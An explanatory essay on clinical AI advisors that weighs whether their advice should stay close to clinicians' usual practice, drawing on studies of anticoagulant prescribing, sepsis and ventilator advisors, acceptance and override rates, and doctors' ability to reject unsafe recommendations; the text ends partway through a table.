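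Prescribing didn't change much after doctors first mentioned the score. Before then, they treated roughly half of their patients, almost regardless of score. Afterward, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points among low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points among high-risk ones. Doctors who had mentioned the score still went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so lack of awareness explains only a small part of the problem.

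Those doctors might have had good reasons. To check, Abaluck and colleagues pooled patient-level data from eight randomised trials of anticoagulants and used machine learning to estimate how much the drug reduces stroke risk for different kinds of patient. They tested the method by checking whether estimates from seven trials predicted the results of the eighth. The estimated reduction in stroke risk over a year was about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range and 3 points for those near the bottom. The CHADS2 score accounted for about half of this variation.

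Abaluck and colleagues then applied the estimates to the veterans. If doctors departed from the score because they recognized who would benefit, the patients they chose should have had larger estimated benefits than the score alone implied, but mostly they didn't. The researchers concluded that doctors allocated the drug about as well as a random rule would have.

The table shows the estimated increase in strokes prevented for a given amount of bleeding. It includes the figures from Abaluck and colleagues' October 2020 version, which measured the increase slightly differently.

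| Change from actual practice | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Every doctor becomes aware of the score | 4% | 1% |
| Doctors treat the same number of patients, strictly by score | 13% | 14% |
| Doctors strictly follow a rule using all the estimated differences in stroke benefit | 38% | 22% |

The 2020 version also gave a headline figure of 47% for a rule that accounted for differences in bleeding risk as well, but in 2022 the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the drug's effect on bleeding varies between patients. The National Bureau of Economic Research abstract gives the gain from stricter adherence as 24%, so an estimate in the low twenties seems reasonable. If doctors treat half of a group of 1,000 patients and prevent 22 strokes a year, a 22% improvement would prevent about five more.

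The estimate for the simple score hardly changed between versions, while the one for the machine-learned rule fell by almost half. A designer comparing a complicated learned policy with a simple one should probably expect the complicated policy's extra gain to shrink similarly.

An advisor trained to imitate these doctors would have gained none of the 14%. One that always recommended the more common choice could have done worse than the doctors by amplifying their biases. Before 2006, patients with low scores were more likely to get the drug than patients with high scores. If doctors treated 52% of low-risk patients and 48% of high-risk patients, an advisor that followed the majority would treat every low-risk patient and no high-risk ones.

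A constraint that only required enough records would not have ruled out the better option here, because doctors often treated and often withheld treatment in every risk group. The same is true of the ventilator settings, since almost a quarter of patients already had volumes near or below 6.0. The designer still has to know which patients should get the better option, and Abaluck and colleagues needed trials to find that out.

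### What doctors know that the record omits

The main argument for deferring to experts is that they know things that aren't in the record. A doctor might withhold an anticoagulant because a patient keeps falling or won't take the tablets reliably. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on doctors not using such information. They tested this as far as they could by adding variables that predict falls, bleeding and whether patients take their medicine. These variables explained very little about which patients got the drug.

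Mistakes by doctors are a plausible alternative explanation. Abaluck and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors overestimated the rate of brain bleeds from warfarin, the usual anticoagulant, more than tenfold. Another study they cite found that doctors prescribe differently after one of their patients has a bleed, even though that bleed provides almost no information about the next patient.

But the trials provide the least evidence about the patients whom doctors worry about most. Three of the eight trials randomised only patients judged eligible for anticoagulants, so they offer no randomised comparison with which to correct doctors' decisions about those judged ineligible. The researchers also counted strokes and bleeds within a year, but a frail patient who is likely to die soon of something else may reasonably care more about other things. Doctors' reluctance to treat patients with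 a high risk of death explains part of the pattern in the data, and that reluctance could reflect fear or good judgment.

Other research does find that doctors use extra information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) found that emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract carried information about the patients' outcomes beyond what a standard risk score contained. Some of this information may have been elsewhere in the record, and the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall.

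Doctors can make worse choices than a rule overall and still know something important that the rule leaves out. Suppose a rule makes the right choice for 80 patients out of 100. Doctors follow it for 60 patients and do the opposite for the other 40, with good reason in 12 cases and by mistake in 28. The doctors then choose correctly for only 64 patients. Someone who could recognize those 12 cases and otherwise followed the rule would choose correctly for 92.

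An advisor can't learn what doctors know but don't record by imitating them. Suppose half of the patients with a given record look worse at the bedside, and doctors usually give a high dose to those patients but not to the others. The records don't distinguish the two groups and show only that about half of the patients got a high dose. The advisor can recommend a high dose to a random half of them or the same dose to all of them, but either way it can't base the dose on how the patient looks, as the doctors did.

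Staying close to practice preserves unrecorded knowledge that applies to everyone with a given record. If doctors never combine two drugs because the combination is dangerous, an advisor that never recommends it avoids the danger, even if no database records the reason. For unrecorded knowledge about particular patients, the doctor's freedom to reject the advice matters instead. Such knowledge is therefore a better argument for keeping a doctor in charge than for making the software copy doctors.

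### Testing whether clinicians can spot the AI

Some researchers propose using similarity to clinicians as a test of safety. In *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test". They built an advisor called AVA for ventilated patients with both sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that often follows sepsis. Their group, the PAIR Center (2025), reports training AVA on data from seven health systems to recommend twelve ventilator settings at once.

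The planned sample is 350 critical care clinicians from six US hospitals. Participants read nine descriptions of real patients, each with a treatment plan that comes at random from either AVA or the clinicians who treated the patient. They guess the source of each plan and rate how safe and appropriate it is. The main result is how often they identify the source correctly. If they can't consistently tell the difference, this would count under the protocol as "a strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness".

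According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, enrollment began in December 2025 and the researchers planned to finish in May 2026. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published results.

Passing would be useful evidence that AVA doesn't often recommend things that clinicians find bizarre. It would also help with a problem the researchers describe, that hospitals want some sign that an advisor works before trying it, but early-stage projects rarely have any. But an advisor could pass and still occasionally be dangerous. Suppose 5% of its plans are so bad that everyone recognizes them as the AI's, and participants guess at random about the rest. They would identify the source correctly 51.25% of the time. With 350 clinicians judging nine plans each, the margin of error would be at least 1.7 percentage points, so this result would be hard to distinguish from guessing.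 The direct safety ratings would probably reveal the problem better than the main result.

Clinicians also can't flag errors that they make themselves. If most of them set ventilator breaths slightly too large, a plan that does the same looks normal. A better plan might stand out. For example, an advisor that reliably followed new evidence on blood pressure in older patients could fail the test because few humans are so consistent.

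The test is easier to pass when practice varies more. PAIR Center's *Improving Sepsis Care with AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* notes that practice varies between clinicians and institutions despite guidelines. A participant who has seen colleagues practice in many different ways has little basis for saying that no human would have written a particular plan.

*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* reports an earlier test of this kind, in which two physicians tried to tell 30 notes written by a language model from 30 written by physicians. They were right 49.2% of the time. The researchers counted the model as passing because the physicians took its notes for human ones in more than 30% of cases. This shows that the notes were convincing, but a convincing note can still contain a wrong diagnosis. Weisenthal cautions against training medical advisors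 to imitate notes.

### Which reference to choose

The choice of reference policy therefore matters as much as the choice of penalty. Average clinician practice is the easiest reference to estimate, but it includes the mistakes most clinicians share.

A designer who wants to copy only the best clinicians will have trouble identifying them. Suppose 50 equally skilled doctors each treat 200 patients, and every patient has a 20% risk of death. By luck alone, the doctor with the best record will probably have a death rate of about 14%. In real data, the doctor with the lowest death rate may also have healthier patients.

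Ranking decisions instead of doctors avoids part of this problem. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a common shortcut mislabels many decisions by treating everything done for survivors as good and everything done for patients who died as bad. Its method starts by picking out decisions that were followed immediately by a bad effect when a better option was evident, which is easier than identifying the best decision. The method then trains three policies: one that imitates the bad decisions, one that imitates the remaining decisions while steering away from the bad ones, and one that mixes the first two. It uses examples from all three to learn a reward that ranks them in the right order, then uses that reward to look for a policy better than any of them.

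Perera and colleagues tried this on records of 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment and 7,234 of diabetes treatment. They estimated 19.6% lower sepsis mortality than under the best competing algorithm, but because the estimate comes from records, it has the usual weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. The definition of a bad decision also matters a lot, because the method could label a treatment bad if it makes a patient briefly worse and then better, or fail to label one that improves the next blood pressure reading and does damage later.

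Designers can also ask experts what they prefer, which may be better than what they do when they are busy. VentPilot, another ventilator advisor, learns from both recorded care and intensive care doctors' stated preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one group of 283 and 3.1 more in another of 1,011. Nobody had assigned these patients to VentPilot's advice, so the difference may have arisen because healthier patients received care that resembled it.

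When clinicians disagree, a natural alternative is to keep the AI's advice close to guidelines instead. *Integrating Clinical Guidelines and AI to Improve Respiratory Failure Management* describes a system that chooses between two kinds of breathing support. One model estimates which would work better for the patient, and a language model then makes the recommendation fit the guidelines. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* reports that, in 1,261 intensive care encounters, treatment that matched this advice was associated with lower mortality and less frequent need for invasive ventilation, though this does not show that following the advice caused the better outcomes.

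Guidelines can also get worse when experts revise them. A successor to CHADS2, published in 2010, added vascular disease. Abaluck and colleagues estimated in the 2020 version of their paper that the new score gave vascular disease too much weight and prevented fewer strokes per bleed than the old one. Both scores predict who is likely to have a stroke, which is related to, but not the same as, who will benefit from the drug.

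Randomised trials are the best reference where they exist, because they compare treatments directly. But they usually report an average effect on one main outcome. Weisenthal notes that a treatment decision also depends on side effects, how the effect varies between patients and what each patient values. Abaluck and colleagues could estimate some of the variation between patients only because eight trials had studied the same question and recorded similar details.

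So a designer will often need different references for different decisions, perhaps trial results for who should get an anticoagulant and ordinary practice for a vasopressor dose that no trial has settled. The designer should also account for what the doctor does with the advice. Weisenthal observes that doctors already weigh their recommendations against prevailing practice. If the software has moved its advice toward common practice and the doctor then does the same, the adjustment is made twice.

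### Why departures are easier to judge in board games

In chess and Go, a program can come closer to expert play by departing somewhat from a model that imitates human players. Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with such imitators and added a search that looks ahead for better moves, with a KL penalty for straying from the imitator. The resulting programs played better than the imitators and also predicted human moves more accurately. Strong players look ahead too, and they avoid blunders that a pure imitator makes.

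The strongest Go programs went much further from human play. Teachers had long discouraged invading a corner at the "3-3 point" early in the game, but superhuman programs did it often, and professionals took it up. A program held close to the human play of 2015 would rarely have tried it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, the quality of play improved and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. Since a program did the rating, players could score well by memorising programs' usual moves without understanding them.

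People accepted the strange moves because the programs that played them kept winning. Go has complete rules and a clear winner, and both players can see the whole board. Winning is also the real goal, so the program doesn't need a proxy reward that could go wrong. A programmer can play from the same position 10,000 times to measure the win rate to within about one percentage point, and a bad move hurts nobody.

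A doctor can't treat the same case twice to compare treatments, and testing even one departure from usual practice, giving vasopressin earlier, took a trial of thousands of patients. If an unusual treatment were as good as the 3-3 invasion is in Go, doctors might need years to find out.

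## What clinicians do with recommendations

Before a recommendation can affect a patient, the software has to show it, and the clinician has to open it, read it, accept all or part of it, and carry it out. Researchers measure acceptance at different steps in this process, so two teams could study the same advisor and report very different acceptance rates.

Suppose an advisor shows one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients. Clinicians open 400 of the recommendations and read 300. They accept 120 in full and 60 in part, and carry out 150 of these 180. For 90 of those 150 patients, they would have done the same thing without the advice.

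| What a report might count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at least in part, out of those read | 180/300 | 60% |
| Accepted in full, out of those read | 120/300 | 40% |
| Accepted at least in part, out of those shown | 180/1,000 | 18% |
| Carried out, out of those shown | 150/1,000 | 15% |
| Changed the patient's care, out of those shown | 60/1,000 | 6% |

Override rates vary for the same reason. Clinicians read and rejected 120 recommendations, which is 40% of those they read and 12% of those shown. Counting every recommendation they didn't accept as an override would give a rate of 82%, although they never read most of those recommendations.

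The bottom row shows why a high acceptance rate is a poor argument for keeping an advisor close to expert practice. An advisor that always recommended what clinicians already planned to do would have nearly perfect acceptance and no effect. To work out whether departures do more good than harm, a designer needs to know how often clinicians carry them out, but most published rates also count advice that matches the clinician's existing plan.

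Real figures vary just as much. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reviews a clinician's notes and points out possible mistakes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% in that time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) put adoption of the same version at about 60%. Clinicians rated only 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, so positive ratings probably cover about 7% of all visits.

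In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics feedback from a language model on their draft care plans for 660 patients. (Jason Abaluck also led the anticoagulant study.) The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients but followed only about a third of the recommendations. Both are possible because the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. If health workers independently followed each one a third of the time, 78% of patients would have at least one change.

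None of these revised plans reached a patient, because a physician separately examined and treated everyone in the study. The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians, who compared the plans without knowing which had used the feedback, saw little or no improvement. Clinicians can therefore like advice and accept it often even when it doesn't improve their decisions.

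### Medication and sepsis alerts

Hospitals have the longest experience with prescribing software that interrupts a doctor to warn about an allergy, a drug interaction or a dose. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians treating outpatients overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of those overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergies.

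These figures are old and come from software that follows fixed rules, but they do show that a single override rate can combine sensible rejections with dangerous ones. They show little about distance from existing practice, because a drug alert normally appears only after a doctor has ordered something that a rule warns against, so nearly every alert, followed or overridden, conflicts with the doctor's plan.

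The problem persists with newer tools. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists three reasons for poor adoption in intensive care and emergency departments: alert fatigue (people stop paying attention because they see too many alerts), lack of trust, and disruption to clinicians' work.

Sepsis alerts warn that a patient may be developing sepsis but usually leave the treatment to the clinician. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note that these systems are generally accurate but have tended not to change treatment or outcomes. One possible reason is that the alerts often give clinicians no new information, or none they can act on.

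One system, TREWS, seemed to do better. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

That difference might reflect which patients get a prompt response. Suppose responding to an alert has no effect, but clinicians respond promptly to 80% of alerts on calm shifts and 30% on busy ones. Suppose also that 12% of patients die on calm shifts and 18% on busy ones, because busy staff have less time for everything. With 1,000 patients on each kind of shift, mortality is 13.6% among patients who get a prompt response and 16.7% among the rest. Adjusting for the patients' condition wouldn't remove this difference, because the cause is the staff's workload.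 Patients with obvious sepsis may also get a faster response and be easier to treat than patients with unusual symptoms.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all patients with and without access to an alert, regardless of who responded. Hospitals can also remove the need for a clinician to notice the alert. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. The system was associated with more calls and fewer deaths, though other changes in care could also explain the association.

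How a hospital delivers advice seems to matter in other settings too. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, found a clear difference between tools built into clinicians' normal work and tools that only issued passive alerts. One US study in the review, of 6,848 pneumonia patients, reported 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. In another, machine-learning prompts raised the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Most clinicians probably already thought these conversations worthwhile, so the prompts may have worked by reminding them.

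### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to request feedback. The new version checks the notes in the background each time a clinician finishes part of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still reject the advice.

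Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians wrote down, so part of the improvement may be better note-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the language model.

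The share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians had apparently learned what caused the alerts and changed their care, or at least their notes, in advance. An acceptance rate does not measure this effect, because a clinician who has learned from earlier advice no longer triggers an alert and so has no new advice to accept.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who are not physicians but provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with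 AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

| Clinician's response to a red alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

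Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 responses, followed it partly in 573 and rejected it in 232. Adherence was therefore either 20% or 77%, depending on whether partial responses count. The panel considered 716 of the responses unjustified. At least 289 of these must have been partial responses, because the other two categories total only 427, so the panel often did not consider following part of the advice a sensible compromise.

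The trial's main outcome, whether treatment fails within two weeks, could also miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Finding such a defect might help the child greatly without changing the two-week outcome. Listening to an infant's heart is ordinary care, so an advisor can give this kind of help while staying very close to expert practice.

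### An emergency department where doctors stopped opening the advice

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, an advisor built from several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% during the trial. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

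With the same hourly decline, a doctor who opened the software for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the falling use to fatigue, which is plausible for the decline within shifts. But later hours may also be busier, or leave a doctor with more unfinished cases. The decline over four weeks needs another explanation, since the hours worked reset with each shift. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the advice was rarely worth the time. They still used it for some cases, and the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

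Patients stayed for 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9.4-minute reduction in consultation time was not statistically significant. The developers of what appears to be the same system had claimed much larger reductions. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes at a hospital in Haifa. The trial's result deserves more weight because the trial had a comparison group.

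Doctors can't object to a recommendation they haven't opened, so moving SHAKED's advice closer to their usual practice would not have fixed this problem directly. It might have helped indirectly if unwelcome advice early in the trial had discouraged doctors from opening later recommendations, but these figures don't show that this happened.

Clinicians who have to ask for advice may also fail to ask when departing from their usual practice would help most. Obong’o and colleagues found that Penda's clinicians often skipped the first version of AI Consult when a case seemed familiar. An advisor that waits for a request will rarely get a chance to correct a clinician's bad habits in such cases. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* suggests a similar pattern in the United States, where 950,000 clinicians sent 270 million queries to the medical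 AI platform OpenEvidence in two and a half years, often about areas outside their own specialty. The figures don't show how often clinicians followed the answers.

### Laboratory evidence on accepting part of a recommendation

Field studies rarely record why a clinician accepted or rejected advice. In a laboratory study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding on fluids and vasopressors for four patients taken from hospital records. Each clinician made one decision alone and three with recommendations from the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis system. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

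| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made all their decisions without being influenced by it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Clinicians who negotiated might agree to start a vasopressor but insist on giving fluid as well, or agree with both treatments but wait to see whether fluid worked first. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, they agreed with the advice about one treatment but not the other. They rated the recommendations' usefulness at 4.6 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the other clinicians.

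The clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's advice about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% of the time when they had not seen it. The advice therefore seems to account for at most about 9 percentage points of the agreement, and with only 24 decisions in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

Seeing the advice may also have moved clinicians away from common practice without moving them to what the AI recommended. Their agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made without AI fell from 63% to 50%. Only 6 of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice fully matched the AI's recommendation. This pattern was not statistically significant either, but it suggests that keeping an AI's advice close to existing practice may not keep clinicians' decisions close to it.

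Suppose most clinicians would give a patient fluid alone, and an advisor recommends a vasopressor alone. A clinician who adds the vasopressor but keeps the fluid gives both treatments, and one who withholds the fluid but rejects the vasopressor gives neither. Even if a designer has checked that the recommended treatment has enough support in the records, the combination the patient receives may have much less. Off-policy evaluation has the same weakness, because it usually estimates what would happen if clinicians followed the advice in full.

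### Whether clinicians resist advice that is far from their own plan

Some comments that Sivaraman and colleagues recorded suggest that advice far from existing practice puts clinicians off. Eight clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines. One rejected its advice, explaining, "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Five compared the advice with their own habits, and some were happy to differ from other clinicians but not to have the AI differ from them. When a chart showed how often other clinicians had chosen each treatment, one participant gave up a plan partly because few others would have chosen it, while another distrusted what others do.

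The study can't show how quickly acceptance falls with distance, because the researchers chose only cases where the AI departed from practice. To measure the effect, a researcher needs to know the clinician's plan before the advice, the advice itself and the final decision. For a dose, one useful measure is the share of the gap that the clinician closes:

w = (final dose − planned dose) / (recommended dose − planned dose)

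If w is 0, the clinician has ignored the advice, and if it is 1, the clinician has adopted it completely. In 2004, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv found in experiments with non-medical questions that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer. Doctors might behave the same way, but they have more expertise and more to lose if they are wrong.

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues come closest to measuring this for medical advice in *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*. In their laboratory study, 13 radiation oncologists and trainees chose mid-treatment doses for past patients with lung or liver cancer. They chose each dose first without the AI, then again after seeing its recommendation. They changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer.

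The further the AI's dose was from the clinician's first dose, the more the clinician tended to move toward it, with correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer. These correlations don't settle whether distance reduces acceptance, because a clinician can make a larger change while closing a smaller share of the gap. Suppose a clinician plans a dose of 2.0 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session, then moves to 2.2 if the AI recommends 2.4, or to 2.5 if it recommends 4.0. The second change is larger, but w, the share of the gap closed, falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

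A correlation could also appear if the advice had no influence. Suppose the AI recommends 2.6, and two clinicians would both settle on 2.4 after some thought, whatever the AI advised. One answers 2.0 at first and the other answers 2.4. The clinician who answered 2.0 starts further from the recommendation and changes more, but only because that answer was hasty. The study had no group that chose again without seeing the AI's advice, so it can't separate this effect from real influence. The recommendation also came with graphs of the predicted benefits and side effects of different doses, and the graphs alone may have changed some minds.

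Clinicians felt more confident in decisions closer to the standard dose, which was 2 gray per session for lung cancer and 10 for liver cancer. They also trusted a recommendation more when their final dose was closer to it. Trust might have led them to follow the recommendation, or they might have trusted it because they already agreed with it.

There is very little field evidence on how clinicians respond to advice that is far from their existing practice. One hint comes from the early testing of AI Consult, when red alerts appeared too often because of gaps in patients' histories. Korom and colleagues considered the requests for more history reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how Penda's clinicians kept records. Penda made these alerts less strict, in effect moving the advice closer to existing practice, because it expected clinicians to ignore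 advice that required too much change.

In the randomised trial, clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 79% in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of prescribing them may be too ingrained to change easily. But only 315 patients had a fever, and the comparison doesn't show how often AI Consult advised against an antibiotic.

Few studies test these tools on current patients. In the review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only 8 of 20 studies evaluated a tool in live or prospective use. A hospital could test the effect of distance by randomly assigning clinicians to versions of the same advisor with different penalty strengths. Clinicians would record a plan before seeing the advice, as the Nigerian health workers did, and researchers could then compare how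 much of the gap between their plan and the advice they closed. Recording a plan first takes time, so this would be hard to do in an emergency.

### Rejections that closeness would not prevent

Clinicians also reject or miss advice for reasons unrelated to how far it is from their plans.

Timing can make a good recommendation hard to follow. Penda first considered running AI Consult when a clinician sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Korom and colleagues describe moving the check to when the clinician finishes each part of the record. The same recommendation is much less awkward to follow at that earlier point.

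Repeated alerts can come from a simple design mistake. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, so clinicians who were still typing could get another red alert about notes they hadn't finished. Penda fixed this by changing what triggered a check.

Some advice doesn't fit the decision a clinician has to make. One of the AI Clinician's five fluid levels is 75 mL over four hours. A participant in the laboratory study had never ordered so little and said, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her". The dose came from how the designers had divided up the records, although the participant seems to be objecting to a departure from usual practice. Penalising such departures would not necessarily remove the 75 mL option, because the software would count that dose as a common choice if many patients had received similar amounts.

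Clinicians may also want information that the software lacks. Eleven of the 24 participants said they would examine the patient further, for example with an ultrasound scan, and some would have used the result to settle a disagreement with the AI. Keeping the advice close to average practice would not supply that information.

When most advice goes unread, keeping it close to existing practice might achieve little, as the example of 1,000 recommendations shows. Suppose clinicians made 40 of the 120 explicit rejections because the advice was too far from existing practice. If moving the advice closer turned all 40 into acceptances, the number accepted at least in part would rise from 180 to 220. If the hospital instead got clinicians to open twice as many recommendations, and they treated the additional ones the same way, the number would rise to 360.

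A closeness constraint can even make fatigue worse, because it produces more advice that repeats what clinicians already intend to do. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that clinicians valued new insights that fit the situation. An advisor held close to practice should therefore probably show nothing when its advice matches the clinician's plan. AI Consult nearly does this: when it finds nothing wrong, it shows only a green tick, which takes almost no time to read.

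## Whether clinicians can tell good departures from bad ones

A designer can let an advisor recommend more departures from practice if clinicians reject the harmful ones. Suppose an advisor recommends 100 departures, of which 60 would help the patient and 40 would do harm. Each helpful departure the clinician carries out scores +2, and each harmful one scores −3. Accepting all of them gives a net score of zero, because 60 × 2 and 40 × 3 both equal 120. Accepting half of each kind also gives zero. But a clinician who accepts 70% of the helpful departures and 30% of the harmful ones gets a net score of 84 − 36 = 48.

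Discrimination is a clinician's ability to accept helpful departures more often than harmful ones. The table shows why the overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of it.

| Helpful ones accepted | Harmful ones accepted | Overall acceptance | Net gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 54% | 48 | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 58% | 96 | 14% |

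In the last three rows, overall acceptance barely changes while the gain goes from 0 to 96.

The last column gives the smallest share of helpful departures at which recommending them does no harm on average. If clinicians can't tell helpful departures from harmful ones, a designer should permit a type of departure only if at least 60% of its recommendations would help. With the 70/30 clinician, 39% is enough. The departures that a looser constraint lets in tend to have less support in the records, so the share of helpful ones probably falls as the constraint loosens. The designer should stop loosening when that share reaches the break-even point.

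To test whether clinicians can tell good departures from bad ones, researchers have to show them some advice known to be bad. They can't do this with real patients, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and written cases.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, once before and once after seeing a recommendation that was presented as an AI system's but that the researchers had invented. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient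 whose blood pressure was already high.

Doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the treatment.

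Junior doctors (less than five years in intensive care) stopped unsafe advice slightly less often than senior doctors, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% of the time, compared with 28%). Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe advice and seniors 91%. An inexperienced doctor may therefore use an advisor reasonably safely on a ward where a senior is available, but less safely when alone at night.

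In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to allowing it.

Unsafe advice still affected doses. After seeing it, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The pattern was reversed for fluid, which they changed by an average of 40 mL per hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in w, the share of the gap between a doctor's initial dose and the advised dose that the doctor closes. So a doctor can refuse a dangerous dose and still move part of the way toward it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would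 limit the harm where senior colleagues are available.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The errors were also large, and an advisor whose doses are 20% too high would be much harder to catch.

### Doctors who follow good advice may follow bad advice too

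In several studies, AI advice changed doctors' decisions, but the researchers didn't include any advice they knew to be wrong. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written sepsis cases. With each case, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

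| What doctors saw | Average difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
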